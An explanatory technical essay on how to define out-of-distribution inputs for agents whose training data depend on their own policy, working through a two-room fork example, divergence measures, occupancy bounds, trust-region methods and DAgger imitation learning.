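# What counts as out of distribution for agents that generate their own training data

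## Why the usual definition fails when the learner produces its own data

In machine learning, an input is out of distribution when it differs from the data that a model learned from. A program that has learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs will still answer "cat" or "dog" when someone shows it a fox, and researchers use the concept to identify such cases, where the answer deserves little trust. The concept developed around systems that learn from a fixed set of examples collected by people. Many systems now produce their own training data, such as robots that learn by trial and error, programs that play board games against themselves, and language models that train on their own answers. These data change whenever the system changes, so it is unclear what an input would have to differ from to count as out of distribution.

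### The fixed-distribution definition

The standard definition rests on what Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the closed-world assumption, that a model's test examples are drawn independently from the same probability distribution as its training examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, describes the same assumption as a contract that is often broken in deployment. In the standard setup, the training data come from a fixed distribution P and later inputs come from a fixed distribution Q. When P and Q are the same, performance on held-back examples is a fair guide to performance in use. An input is out of distribution when it is unlikely under P.

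Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the definition as a test that one can run. Estimate P from the training set, compute for each new input x the score

$$s(x) = -\log P(x)$$

and reject the input if the score reaches a chosen threshold. With natural logarithms, an input of probability one in ten scores 2.3 and an input of probability one in a million scores 13.8. In Valdenegro-Toro's words, "The training set of your model defines what is out of distribution".

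The test has weak points even when the data never change. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, point out that a threshold on probability density can admit inputs that the source of the training data would never produce. For example, if a biased coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, yet anyone who saw that sequence would suspect a different coin. One remedy from information theory is to test against the typical set, which contains the outcomes whose probability is close to what the source usually yields. But D'Angelo and Henning note that such a test works only on sets of inputs, not on a single input.

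Detectors also make obvious mistakes. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits, showed it pictures of clothing and used its uncertainty as the detection score. In a random pair of one clothing picture and one digit, the clothing scored higher about 97 per cent of the time, but the network was still highly confident about some of the clothes. These are all difficulties of measurement, since nobody doubts that the digits are the right thing to compare the clothes with.

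That certainty is lost when the learner gathers its own data. Valdenegro-Toro attributes the decline of models after release to a fixed data set in a changing world, but an agent's data set may change even when the world does not.

### Policies and the data they leave behind

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step, the agent picks an action in the environment's current state, and the environment returns a number, called the reward, and moves to a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability π(a|s) of choosing each action a in each state s. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards from one run. Training aims for a large total reward, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ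 = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

The data that a policy produces have a distribution of their own. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define the discounted occupancy distribution of a policy π as

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[\,p_0(s,a) + \gamma\,p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \dots\right]$$

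Here pₜ(s,a) is the probability that an agent with policy π is in state s and takes action a at step t. These probabilities are weighted by γ^t and added up over all steps from step 0, and the factor 1 − γ makes the result sum to one over all state-action pairs. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) calls this distribution the policy's statistical "footprint" because it describes which states the agent tends to be in and what it tends to do there. The footprint depends on the environment as well as the policy, since the environment determines where each action leads. An RL agent that collects its own experience therefore has no distribution P before training starts, because there are no data until there is a policy.

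RL methods differ in how closely they tie learning to the data the current policy produces. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets out the usual division, which is based on the data each update uses. In on-policy learning, every update uses data that the current version of the policy has just produced. Off-policy learning can also use data from other policies, most often the agent's own earlier versions. An off-policy agent typically stores past experience in a replay buffer, which holds a mixture of data from every version so far if it discards nothing. In offline learning, the agent trains on a fixed dataset that some other policy collected.

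Offline learning is closest to the standard picture because its training set is fixed. But a policy that improves on its data must act differently from what the data show, so it may reach states that the data don't contain. Levine and colleagues give the example of a learner that copies correct actions from a fixed record and errs at a rate ε on states like those in the record. Over a run of H steps, the best possible bound on its expected mistakes grows with H²ε, because one mistake can lead it into unfamiliar states, where it keeps making mistakes. If the learner instead trains on correct actions for the states it reaches itself, the bound grows with Hε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1, ignoring constants. So there are good reasons to let a learner produce its own data, even though doing so makes it harder to define what is novel.

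### The circle

In one round of on-policy training, the agent runs its current policy, π₁, and records some trajectories. For each action, the training algorithm adds up the rewards that followed and compares the total with an average. It then makes actions with better-than-average totals more probable and the others less probable, which gives a new policy, π₂. Because π₂ assigns different probabilities to actions, the agent visits different states, and the next batch of trajectories comes from a different occupancy distribution. The algorithm computes π₃ from that batch, and so on.

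Off-policy learning also changes the data the learner encounters, but through more steps. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos et al., 2026) describes these steps for methods that learn a value estimate, a prediction of how much reward each action will bring. The training data shape the value estimate, the value estimate guides the new policy, and the new policy visits a new set of states. The resulting mismatch between old and new data comes from learning itself, so it is not evidence that the environment has changed. The theory of performative prediction, which studies models whose use alters the data they encounter, addresses whether this cycle ever settles.

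The dependence of the data on the policy also affects how fast the agent can learn. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analyses a one-step problem in which one action earns the reward and the policy picks it with probability u. An on-policy update is then proportional to u(1 − u), because the agent learns from the action only when it takes it. A supervised learner receives the right answer every time, whatever its own behaviour, and its update is proportional to 1 − u. When u is 0.01, these come to 0.0099 and 0.99, so the on-policy agent gets a signal a hundred times weaker.

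RL is the most familiar case of a learner shaping its own training data, but not the only one. In self-play, an agent's opponents or partners are copies or earlier versions of itself, so an update changes both how the agent acts and what it faces. A language model can also be trained on text it wrote, sometimes after a filter or grader has selected which texts to keep. *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Adaptively Selected Data* (2025) distinguishes between these cases. In self-training, the model changes the sample directly by adding examples to its own training set, whereas in RL the learner affects its future data through the environment. A language model that earns rewards for its answers is near the border between the two, because its state is the text so far, its action is the next token, and its own output makes up most of the state that follows.

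### The agent at the fork

In a small example, an agent starts every trip at a fork and enters either the left room or the right room. The rooms never change, and the left one gives slightly more reward. The agent trains on-policy for 100 rounds of 100 trips each, and training makes it go right less often. Its probability of going right falls in equal steps of about half a percentage point, from 0.50 in round 1 to 0.01 in round 100. The equal steps keep the arithmetic simple. By Schaul and colleagues' formula, a real learner's probability would fall more slowly as it neared zero.

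Suppose the agent stays in whichever room it enters and γ is 0.9. Then the fork takes up 10 per cent of the occupancy distribution in every round, and the rooms share the other 90 per cent. The right room's share falls from 45 per cent in round 1 to 0.9 per cent in round 100.

Whether the right room is now novel depends on which training data we count. The full training record includes about 2,550 visits to it in 10,000 trips, but the last round includes only about one, with a 37 per cent chance of none. If the agent is placed in the right room after round 100, the input is therefore common by the first count and rare by the second, even though the agent learned from the data in both.

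The fixed-distribution definition does not settle the question because it assumes one training distribution P, and the fork has produced a hundred. Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022), in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, describe the same problem for on-policy RL in general, where the training data change throughout but the supervised definition needs a known, fixed training distribution. The field has not agreed on a replacement. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) notes the lack of a concrete definition, and competing proposals use different criteria, including changes in the environment (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024, *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*).

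### Two measures of difference

Researchers in this field often use two measures of how far apart any two distributions are, and the fork illustrates both. P₁ is the distribution of the agent's choice in round 1 (right 0.50, left 0.50), and P₁₀₀ is the distribution in round 100 (right 0.01, left 0.99).

Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. To compute it, take the difference for each outcome, ignore the signs, add up and halve:

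$$TV(P_1, P_{100}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.50-0.01| + |0.50-0.99|\right) = 0.49$$

The scale runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that share no outcomes. The order of the two makes no difference.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, works with ratios. Imagine that the trips really come from P₁ while an observer expects P₁₀₀. For each outcome, ask how many times more probable it is under the true distribution than under the expected one, take the logarithm, and average over the outcomes as they really occur:

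$$KL(P_1 \,\|\, P_{100}) = 0.50 \ln\frac{0.50}{0.01} + 0.50 \ln\frac{0.50}{0.99} \approx 1.61$$

A value of 1.61 means that an average trip favours the true distribution by a factor of about five (e to the power 1.61). The order matters this time. If the trips come from P₁₀₀ and the observer expects P₁, the result is

$$KL(P_{100} \,\|\, P_1) = 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.50} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.50} \approx 0.64$$

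An observer who expects almost no right turns but sees many should be more surprised than one who expects an even split but sees almost all left turns.

The two measures treat rare outcomes differently. If the final probability of going right were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the total variation distance from round 1 would rise only from 0.49 to 0.4999, while KL(P₁ ‖ P₁₀₀) would more than double, to 3.91. If the probability were zero, the KL divergence would be infinite. Zhu and colleagues count this among the practical drawbacks of KL divergence in RL, where an agent early in training often visits states that the comparison data do not contain. They also observe that KL divergence compares probabilities point by point and ignores how similar the points are. Total variation ignores this too, so neither measure at the fork depends on whether the right room is a mirror image of the left or has no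 floor.

Either measure needs two distributions. The agent's current policy can supply one, but there are several options for the other, and the result depends heavily on which is used. The total variation distance from round 100 is 0.005 to round 99, 0.245 to the record of all 10,000 trips, and 0.49 to round 1.

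## Choosing what to compare new inputs with

Each of the three distances at the fork uses a different reference distribution, which is the body of data or conditions against which we call an input familiar or new. Wibowo and colleagues found that RL papers on distributional shift also differ in what they compare, from trajectories and state-action visits to offline and online data. For a learner that produces its own data there are five main candidates, and each answers a different question:

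- The current policy's occupancy distribution. Does the agent, as it behaves now, regularly meet this input?
- Everything seen in training. Has the agent ever met it?
- The starting policy's data. Would the agent have met it before it learned anything?
- The set of training environments. Could any policy have met it during training?
- An observer's predictive model. Does it surprise a particular person or program that has been watching?

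### States that the current policy still visits

Bykovets and colleagues argue that what counts as familiar depends on how the agent trains. In offline RL, they count everything in the dataset, including the poor trajectories, because the agent trains on all of it repeatedly. With a large replay buffer, states that only outdated policies visited still count, since the agent keeps learning to predict their value. In on-policy RL, they count only a narrow band of states along the active policy's own trajectories. Both the policy and the value estimator learn only from that policy's data, and neural networks tend to forget what they learned earlier when training moves on to other data (catastrophic forgetting). On this argument, states that the agent met early and then stopped visiting are now out of distribution, and what counts as familiar is specific to one trained policy.

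At the fork, the right room has a probability of 0.01 in round 100, which gives it a score of 4.6 on the −log P test. If the cut-off is 3, which corresponds to a probability of about 5 per cent, the room is out of distribution. For an agent with a buffer of all 10,000 trips, the room's probability is about 0.255 and its score is 1.4, so it would count as familiar. (As shares of the occupancy distribution, these probabilities are a tenth smaller.) With a buffer of the last 20 rounds, the probability is 0.057 and the score is 2.9, just under the cut-off. With the last 10 rounds, they are 0.032 and 3.4, so shortening the buffer from 20 rounds to 10 would put the room out of distribution even though the room itself hasn't changed.

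The argument depends on forgetting, which Bykovets and colleagues assumed but did not test. They collected familiar states by running each finished policy in its normal environment. For unfamiliar states, they changed the physics of simulated robots and took scenes from Atari levels that their agents had not yet reached. They did not include states that an agent had once visited often and then stopped visiting, like those in the right room.

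Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) provide better evidence that familiarity depends on the policy. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, they tested agents in environments that never changed. They trained 160 agents to control simulated robots, then had each one take over partway through another agent's successful run. The takeovers began from five states in each of the other agent's best 100 runs out of 200. The new agent passed if it went a set number of steps without falling. Agents trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the on-policy algorithm that Bykovets and colleagues studied, failed in 3.9 per cent of ordinary tests on a humanoid robot but in 81.6 per cent of takeovers from other PPO agents. The agents had learned to balance in different postures, and a plot of the states that six of them visited showed almost no overlap.

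These failures show how narrow an agent's experience can be, but not that it has forgotten anything, since it may never have been in the posture it took over. Lan and colleagues also restarted agents from their own old states during training, which in most settings cut one algorithm's failure rate by a factor of more than three. That fits the forgetting argument, though restarting from an old state also takes an agent to states it has never visited. An unfamiliar state also need not be dangerous. On a four-legged robot, different agents' states were again well separated, yet PPO agents failed in only 3.5 per cent of takeovers from one another, probably because four legs make the robot hard to topple.

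Work on language models complicates the premise. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared on-policy RL with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. At similar performance on the new task, the RL models kept significantly more of their earlier knowledge. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the new and original policies, measured on the new task. On-policy RL tended to find solutions close to the original policy. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the difference to the use of on-policy data. Training on examples that the initial model generated once was not enough to protect old abilities, but having the model generate new examples at every epoch (a pass through the training data) substantially reduced forgetting.

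Neither result contradicts Bykovets and colleagues outright. They compare on-policy agents with agents that keep rehearsing old data, and on-policy training can cause less forgetting than imitation but more than rehearsal. Given the language-model results, though, a low visit count alone is not enough to conclude that an agent has lost a skill. To test this at the fork, one would have to put the agent in the right room and compare its choices there with those it made in round 1.

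### The whole record and the starting point

In *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) compare each new state of the world with a record of every state the agent has experienced so far. They stress that this record is external to the agent and independent of what it remembers. Roughly, a state is novel if its dissimilarity to the record exceeds a threshold. Both the measure of dissimilarity and the threshold depend on the task. Under this definition, the right room cannot become novel again, however long the agent stays away, because the record already contains about 2,550 visits to it.

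The full record suits questions about history, such as whether an accident involved a situation that training had covered. It is a poor guide to what the agent can do now if the agent has forgotten some of what it learned. Boult and colleagues also distinguish novelty from harm, which they measure as regret, the extra loss compared with the best possible action. In their example, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. A near-optimal agent did just as well with new values for gravity or pole length, so those worlds were novel but harmless.

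The starting policy's data have a narrower use in showing what training has added or taken away. Judged against those data, the right room is as ordinary as the left one, and training later made it rare.

### Definitions that require a changed environment

Other researchers reserve the term "out of distribution" for changes in the environment. *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of an automated vehicle in a warehouse. It distinguishes the states the vehicle has already explored, a "novelty region" that the vehicle could still explore during training, and an out-of-distribution region whose samples come from a different distribution. An aisle that the vehicle has never entered but could have entered is therefore novel but not out of distribution. In 2023 Haider and several co-authors proposed a stricter definition, which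 Nasvytis and colleagues quote. It counts only "severe perturbations of the Markov Decision Process", the formal description of an environment's states, actions, transitions and rewards. The definition requires a change in what the system means, such as new dynamics.

Nasvytis and colleagues object that this leaves no name for faults in what the agent observes. In their example, a hailstorm disturbs a self-driving car's camera images and makes the road slippery. They therefore divide anomalies into sensory ones, which change the agent's observations but not the environment's dynamics, and semantic ones, which change the dynamics. They count both as out of distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, uses the same division, with nightfall as an example of a sensory shift and a change in tyre friction as an example of a semantic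 one.

Test suites often take the same approach. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) creates unfamiliar versions of the cart-and-pole task by setting gravity, the masses, the pole's length or the pushing force to between a tenth and ten times its normal value. For the video game Pong, it corrupts the images. It tests detectors on a changed version only if the trained agent fails in it.

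These definitions suit a learner that produces its own data because the reference stays fixed. The fork's rooms are the same in round 100 as in round 1, so no change of policy can make the right-hand room out of distribution. Wibowo and colleagues, who trace shifts to five components of the agent's interaction with its environment, likewise don't count ordinary policy updates as shifts. The disadvantage is that such definitions leave out gaps in the agent's own experience. For example, the humanoid agents that failed in four out of five takeovers did so in a simulator whose dynamics had not changed.

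Much then depends on what counts as part of the environment. Haider and colleagues include the distribution of starting states, and they list an unusual starting position among their warehouse hazards. If the agent at the fork chooses to go right, its environment hasn't changed. If an engineer places it in the right-hand room, its starting position has changed, so on this broader view its environment has changed too. The same reasoning would reclassify the relay takeovers as changes in the environment.

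### Separating unfamiliar states from changed environments

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* combines the two views. Execution is out of distribution in the state-based sense when the agent reaches a state that it met too rarely in training. It is out of distribution in the environment-based sense when actions in deployment lead to new states with different probabilities from those in training. The paper argues for covering both because detectors that look for uncertain value estimates can miss perturbations, while detectors that look for changed transitions can miss unfamiliar states. One condition is meant to capture both cases:

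$$\mathbb{P}\left(\mathbb{E}_{T_t}[s] \neq s_2\right) > \delta$$

Here the agent takes its chosen action and reaches state s₂. T_t is the distribution of next states that it experienced in training after the same state and action. The condition holds if the probability that s₂ differs from the expected next state is greater than a threshold δ. If states are categories, which have no average, the most frequent next state replaces the expected one.

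This condition also counts purely random outcomes as out of distribution. Suppose an action rolls a fair die, with a separate state for each face. The next roll will differ from the face that came up most often in training about five times in six. With δ at 0.5, the roll is out of distribution even after a million rolls. The paper includes such cases deliberately, on the grounds that the agent's choice of action hardly affects the outcome, but this means an input can be out of distribution without being new.

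The phrase "in training" also leaves open which data to compare new inputs with. The detector in the paper learns from runs of the finished policy, and its tests for unfamiliar states use states that this policy rarely enters, such as high speeds in a pendulum task. In practice, the reference is therefore close to the current policy's occupancy distribution, and the right room would probably count as a state-based case despite its 2,550 visits.

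Some states are unfamiliar because no policy could have visited them during training. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, call a state reachable if some policy has a non-zero probability of encountering it during training, and unreachable otherwise. Changing the policy does not change which states are reachable. In one of their examples, an agent has to move to the centre of a cross. It trains on four versions of the task, each with its own starting position and background colour, and is tested on a white background, which none of the four has. An agent that trains only on the best path in each version can learn to choose its move by the colour, which does not help on white. If it trains on all reachable states, colour no longer predicts the correct move.

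Weltevrede and colleagues nevertheless call generalization to unreachable states in-distribution, because their training and test environments come from the same distribution. So "the set of training environments" can mean either the particular environments in which the agent trained or the wider family from which its designers drew them. A state that the agent can't reach in any of the four training environments can still occur in another environment from that family.

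### An observer who tries to predict

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, place the reference outside the learner. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be game strategies, research papers or successive versions of a policy. An observer builds a statistical model from the artifacts up to time t and uses it to predict a later one, at time T. The loss ℓ(t,T) measures how bad the prediction is. The system displays novelty if

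$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words, stop the observer's learning at any time and pick any later artifact. There is always a still later one that the observer would, on average, predict less well. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t'\in(t,T):\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

The observer predicts any artifact better after seeing more of what came before it. A system is open-ended for an observer if it meets both conditions, which together rule out noise such as television static.

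Even in the fork example, whether the policies count as novel depends on the observer. Here the artifacts are the agent's 100 policies, and the loss is the gap between the predicted and actual probability of going right. One observer always predicts that later policies will match the last one it saw. If it stops learning after round 10, it is off by 0.05 for round 20 and by 0.45 for round 100. If it stops after round 90, it is off by only 0.05 for round 100. For this observer, the policies are learnable and remain novel until training ends. Another observer works out after two rounds that the probability falls in equal steps. Its predictions are exact from then on, so no later policy is novel to it.

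Hughes and colleagues deliberately define novelty relative to an observer. Once the observer is fixed, an experimenter can test a claim of novelty by measuring how well people predict the system. The definition also explains why observers can disagree about what is novel. In the paper's example, a mouse, an aerospace engineering student and a superintelligent alien look at a series of aircraft designs. The mouse cannot learn from the designs and the alien may not find them new, but the student finds them both novel and learnable. The definition also covers forgetting. Someone who reads increasingly hard encyclopedia articles but forgets what a derivative is will find the article on the chain rule harder, so a longer reading history no longer helps.

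The drawback is that whether something is novel or familiar depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of an oracle that knows the optimal strategy for the board game Go and predicts only how often other players will beat it. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go through self-play, would not be novel to this oracle. An observer could also create novelty through its choice of loss, so Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix its loss in advance, without knowledge of the system. Novelty in this sense also doesn't guarantee that a system has explored its problem thoroughly.

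The definition applies to an endless sequence, but a detector usually has to judge one input. The detector can still use the loss from the definition, by freezing a specified observer's model at a stated time and measuring how badly it predicts the input.

### Three rooms at the fork

Two more cases show the differences between the references more clearly. In one, somebody repaints the right room after round 100 but doesn't change its layout or rewards. In the other, somebody unlocks a third room that stayed shut throughout training. In the table, the cut-off is still about 5 per cent, the agent sees in colour, and the observer is an engineer who has the floor plan but doesn't know about the paint.

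| Reference | Right room, unchanged | Right room, repainted | Third room, unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy's occupancy | New (0.01) | New | New |
| Everything seen in training | Familiar (about 0.255) | New colour, familiar layout | New |
| Starting policy's data | Familiar (0.50) | New colour, familiar layout | New |
| Training environments | Familiar | Changed observations: out of distribution for Nasvytis and colleagues, but not under the 2023 definition | Out of distribution, because a door that never opened now does |
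| The engineer's expectations | Familiar | Surprising | Familiar |

The unchanged room is new only when compared with the first reference. Calling it out of distribution is a claim about the agent's present habits, and someone who disagrees may be talking about the building instead.

Whether the repainted room is out of distribution depends on when two inputs count as the same. The paint would not change the inputs of an agent that steers by distance sensors. An agent that works from images would receive new pixels, and if it has learned to steer by colour, as in the example of the cross, the paint could mislead it even though the layout is familiar. Someone therefore has to choose which features to compare before a count of past visits means anything.

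Only the engineer, who knows the floor plan, expects the third room. That is no reason to trust the agent there, because the agent's data never included the floor plan. The room is an environment-based case because the door behaves differently from before, and also a state-based case because the agent has never visited the states behind it.

### Different parts of the system have different references

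A trained system usually contains several parts that learned from different data. Besides a policy and a value estimator, some systems have a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a behaviour and typically learns from their ratings of an earlier policy's behaviour. A human overseer compares new inputs with what that person has watched, read and remembered, which differs from the data any of these parts learned from.

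Suppose the agent at the fork is a system of this kind. Its value estimator trains on the full record, and its reward model learned from people's ratings of trips in round 1. The right room then has a probability of 0.01 under the current policy, 0.255 in the value estimator's training data and 0.50 in the reward model's. The agent may act badly there even though the value estimator and reward model evaluate its actions accurately.

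The reverse can happen in the left room. By round 100, the agent may have learned a trick there that didn't appear in any round 1 trip. The trick is then in distribution for the policy but out of distribution for the reward model, so the reward model's high score for it is not very reliable. An overseer who has read only the last 100 trips will know the trick well but may never have come across the right room.

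Bykovets and colleagues measure uncertainty in the policy and in the value estimator separately, and the two measures can disagree with each other or with visit counts. In their experiments with a simulated four-legged robot, the value estimates were markedly uncertain at the start of an episode, when the robot is still in the air. Every episode begins this way, so the state is common. The estimates are probably uncertain there because no action is much better than another until the robot lands. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection* considers a related case, in which the next step is familiar but its value is uncertain. The paper attributes this to unfamiliar states further ahead, whose uncertainty carries back to the present state.

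When people and machines judge differently, Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers for safety. A superhuman system might have a better memory than people, so it could keep learning from its own output after people could no longer follow it.

### Choosing by purpose

The choice of reference should depend on the decision it will inform. When deciding whether to trust an output, the agent's developers should compare the input with the data that trained the part of the system that produced the output, giving old data less weight if tests show that the part has forgotten them. To detect a change in the world, they should compare the present environment with the training environments, because visit counts also shift when the agent itself changes. The starting policy's data are the right reference for measuring what training has added. A prediction that people will be surprised should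 specify which people and what they have already seen, and should be checked by testing what those people predict.

Some decisions need more than one of these comparisons. Before sending the fork agent through the right room again, an engineer should check that the room is unchanged and that the agent can still find its way around it.

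## Measuring how far a policy change carries the agent from its data

The agent at the fork makes one choice per trip, so the effect of a policy change on its data is easy to see. Most agents choose again at every step. A change that is negligible at each step can add up until much of the new data comes from states the old policy never reached.

### Why small changes in action can move an agent far

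Suppose an agent walks along a mountain ledge above a valley that it cannot climb out of. Its old policy always stays on the path, so its data contain no states from the valley. The new policy is the same except that it steps off the path into the valley with probability 0.01 at each step. At every point on the path, the total variation distance between the two policies' choices is only 0.01. But under the new policy, the chance of still being on the path is 90 per cent after 10 steps and 37 per cent after 100. The valley's share of the new policy's occupancy distribution is 8 per cent if the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 50 per cent if it is 0.99, because a γ closer to 1 gives more weight to later steps.

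Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved an upper limit on this effect. For an old policy π and a new policy π′,

$$\|d^{\pi'} - d^{\pi}\|_1 \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\left[TV(\pi',\pi)[s]\right]$$

The left-hand side is the L1 distance between the two policies' occupancy distributions over states. It is twice their total variation distance, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The expectation on the right is the total variation distance between the two policies' action distributions, averaged over the states the old policy visits. Engineers can therefore estimate it before they run the new policy.

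The proof multiplies two quantities. The first is a bound on how far the change of policy can shift the distribution of next states in one step, which is twice the average variation. The second is the total discounted weight of the later steps, since the shift can persist for the rest of the run. This weight is at most γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ).

With an average variation of 0.01, the bound is 0.18 at γ = 0.9 and 1.98 at γ = 0.99. Since the maximum is 2, the second figure rules out almost nothing. How close the bound comes to the true distance depends on the environment:

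| Case | γ | Average variation | Bound | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, round 1 to round 100 | 0.9 | 0.049 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Ledge, no way back | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Ledge, no way back | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.99 |
| Ledge with a staircase | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

The agent changes its choice by 0.49 only at the fork, which accounts for a tenth of the occupancy. The bound is exact there because the agent makes one choice per trip, and that choice determines where it spends the rest of the trip. In the last row, the staircase returns the agent to the path one step after it leaves, and the calculation treats the whole path as one state. The policy change is the same size on both ledges, but the data differ about fifty times more when mistakes are permanent. Predicting how unfamiliar a policy's new data will be therefore requires some knowledge of the environment,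 as well as a measure of how much the policy has changed.

### What the new policy will earn

The same problem arises when one tries to predict whether a new policy will do better. Sham Kakade and John Langford gave an exact formula in 2002, the performance difference lemma. In Achiam and colleagues' notation, it reads

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \;=\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\left[A^{\pi}(s,a)\right]$$

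J is a policy's expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. The advantage A^π(s,a) is how much more reward the agent can expect from taking action a in state s and then following the old policy than from following the old policy throughout. The lemma averages the advantages of the new policy's actions over the states that policy visits, then scales the average up to a whole run.

Before running a new policy, nobody has data on the states it will visit. Training algorithms therefore often use the old policy's states, which is accurate for very small policy changes but can fail badly for larger ones.

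Suppose that the left room at the fork gives a reward of 1 per step, the right room gives 0.9 and the fork itself gives nothing, with γ at 0.9. The right room also has a lever that raises the reward to 2 on any step when the agent pulls it, but the round 100 policy never does. A new policy that always goes right and always pulls the lever would have a discounted return of 18, against 9.0 for the old one. The lemma gives this gain of 9.0 correctly because it uses the new policy's occupancy, 90 per cent of which is in the right room. Only 0.9 per cent of the old policy's occupancy is there, so an estimate based on the old policy's data gives the lever's advantage a hundredth of the correct weight and predicts a loss of 0.8. An algorithm that used this estimate would reject the much better policy even if it had the exact value of every advantage.

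Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this choice of states can also hide a problem completely. Mandal constructs an environment that reacts to the deployed policy. In it, a mixture of policies looks impossible to improve if one weights advantages by the states the deployed policies visit, but weighting them by the states a rival policy would visit shows that every mixture falls short by at least a fixed amount.

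### Trust regions

Trust-region methods deal with the problem by limiting the size of each update. Achiam and colleagues show that the true gain is at least the estimate from old states minus a penalty:

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\;\ge\;G_{old}\;-\;\frac{2\gamma A_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D$$

Here G_old is the gain estimated from the old policy's states, and D is the average total variation distance between the two policies' action distributions in those states. A_max is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average advantage of the new policy's actions. The penalty follows from the occupancy bound, since the estimate can be wrong only as far as the two policies visit different states. An algorithm that always maximized the right-hand side would never make the policy worse, apart from sampling errors. But the penalty is large when γ is close to 1, so the steps would be very small.

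Practical methods replace the penalty with a fixed limit, δ, on the new policy's average KL divergence from the current one. They run the current policy, estimate the advantages, choose the policy with the best estimated gain within that limit, and repeat with the new policy. The limit on KL divergence also limits total variation, which cannot exceed √(KL/2).

Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995 to train simulated robots. With these settings, the average variation can be as high as 0.07 and the occupancy bound is 28. The maximum possible value is 2, so the bound put no useful limit on where the new policy would go. The method still worked well on tasks where the robots had to earn rewards while keeping a safety cost below a limit, and it approximately enforced that limit in every environment. Perhaps most mistakes in these tasks were more like the ledge with the staircase than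 the one without.

A trust region also constrains behaviour in each state only in proportion to how often the old policy visits that state. Suppose the round 100 agent pulls the lever half the time when it enters the right room, and an update changes that to 1 per cent. The KL divergence in that room is 0.64, but the room accounts for only 0.9 per cent of the occupancy, so the update adds less than 0.006 to the average. A single update could therefore change behaviour this much in a rare state without reaching a limit of 0.01. The limit also applies to each update separately, so many permitted steps can add up to a large change.

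### Compounding error and DAgger

In imitation learning, the old policy is an expert and the new one is a learner that copies it. The bounds on copying mistakes mentioned earlier come from this setting. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a learner that picks the wrong action with probability ε on the states the expert visits. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the learner's expected cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100, which is equivalent to a mistake of cost 1 at every step.

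This is a worst case, but large losses do occur. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the correct previous item, then has to use its own predictions instead. With the same T and ε, their formula for the example gives about 29 expected mistakes, compared with one if the program always received the correct previous item.

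Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the expert's states and actions.
2. The learner performs the task itself and reaches some states that the expert never would.
3. The expert labels those states with the action that it would have taken there.
4. The learner adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and trains again, and the process returns to step 2.

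The expert can also share control in early rounds so that a poor learner doesn't waste time in irrelevant states. In tests by Ross and colleagues, DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game, with a human expert, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

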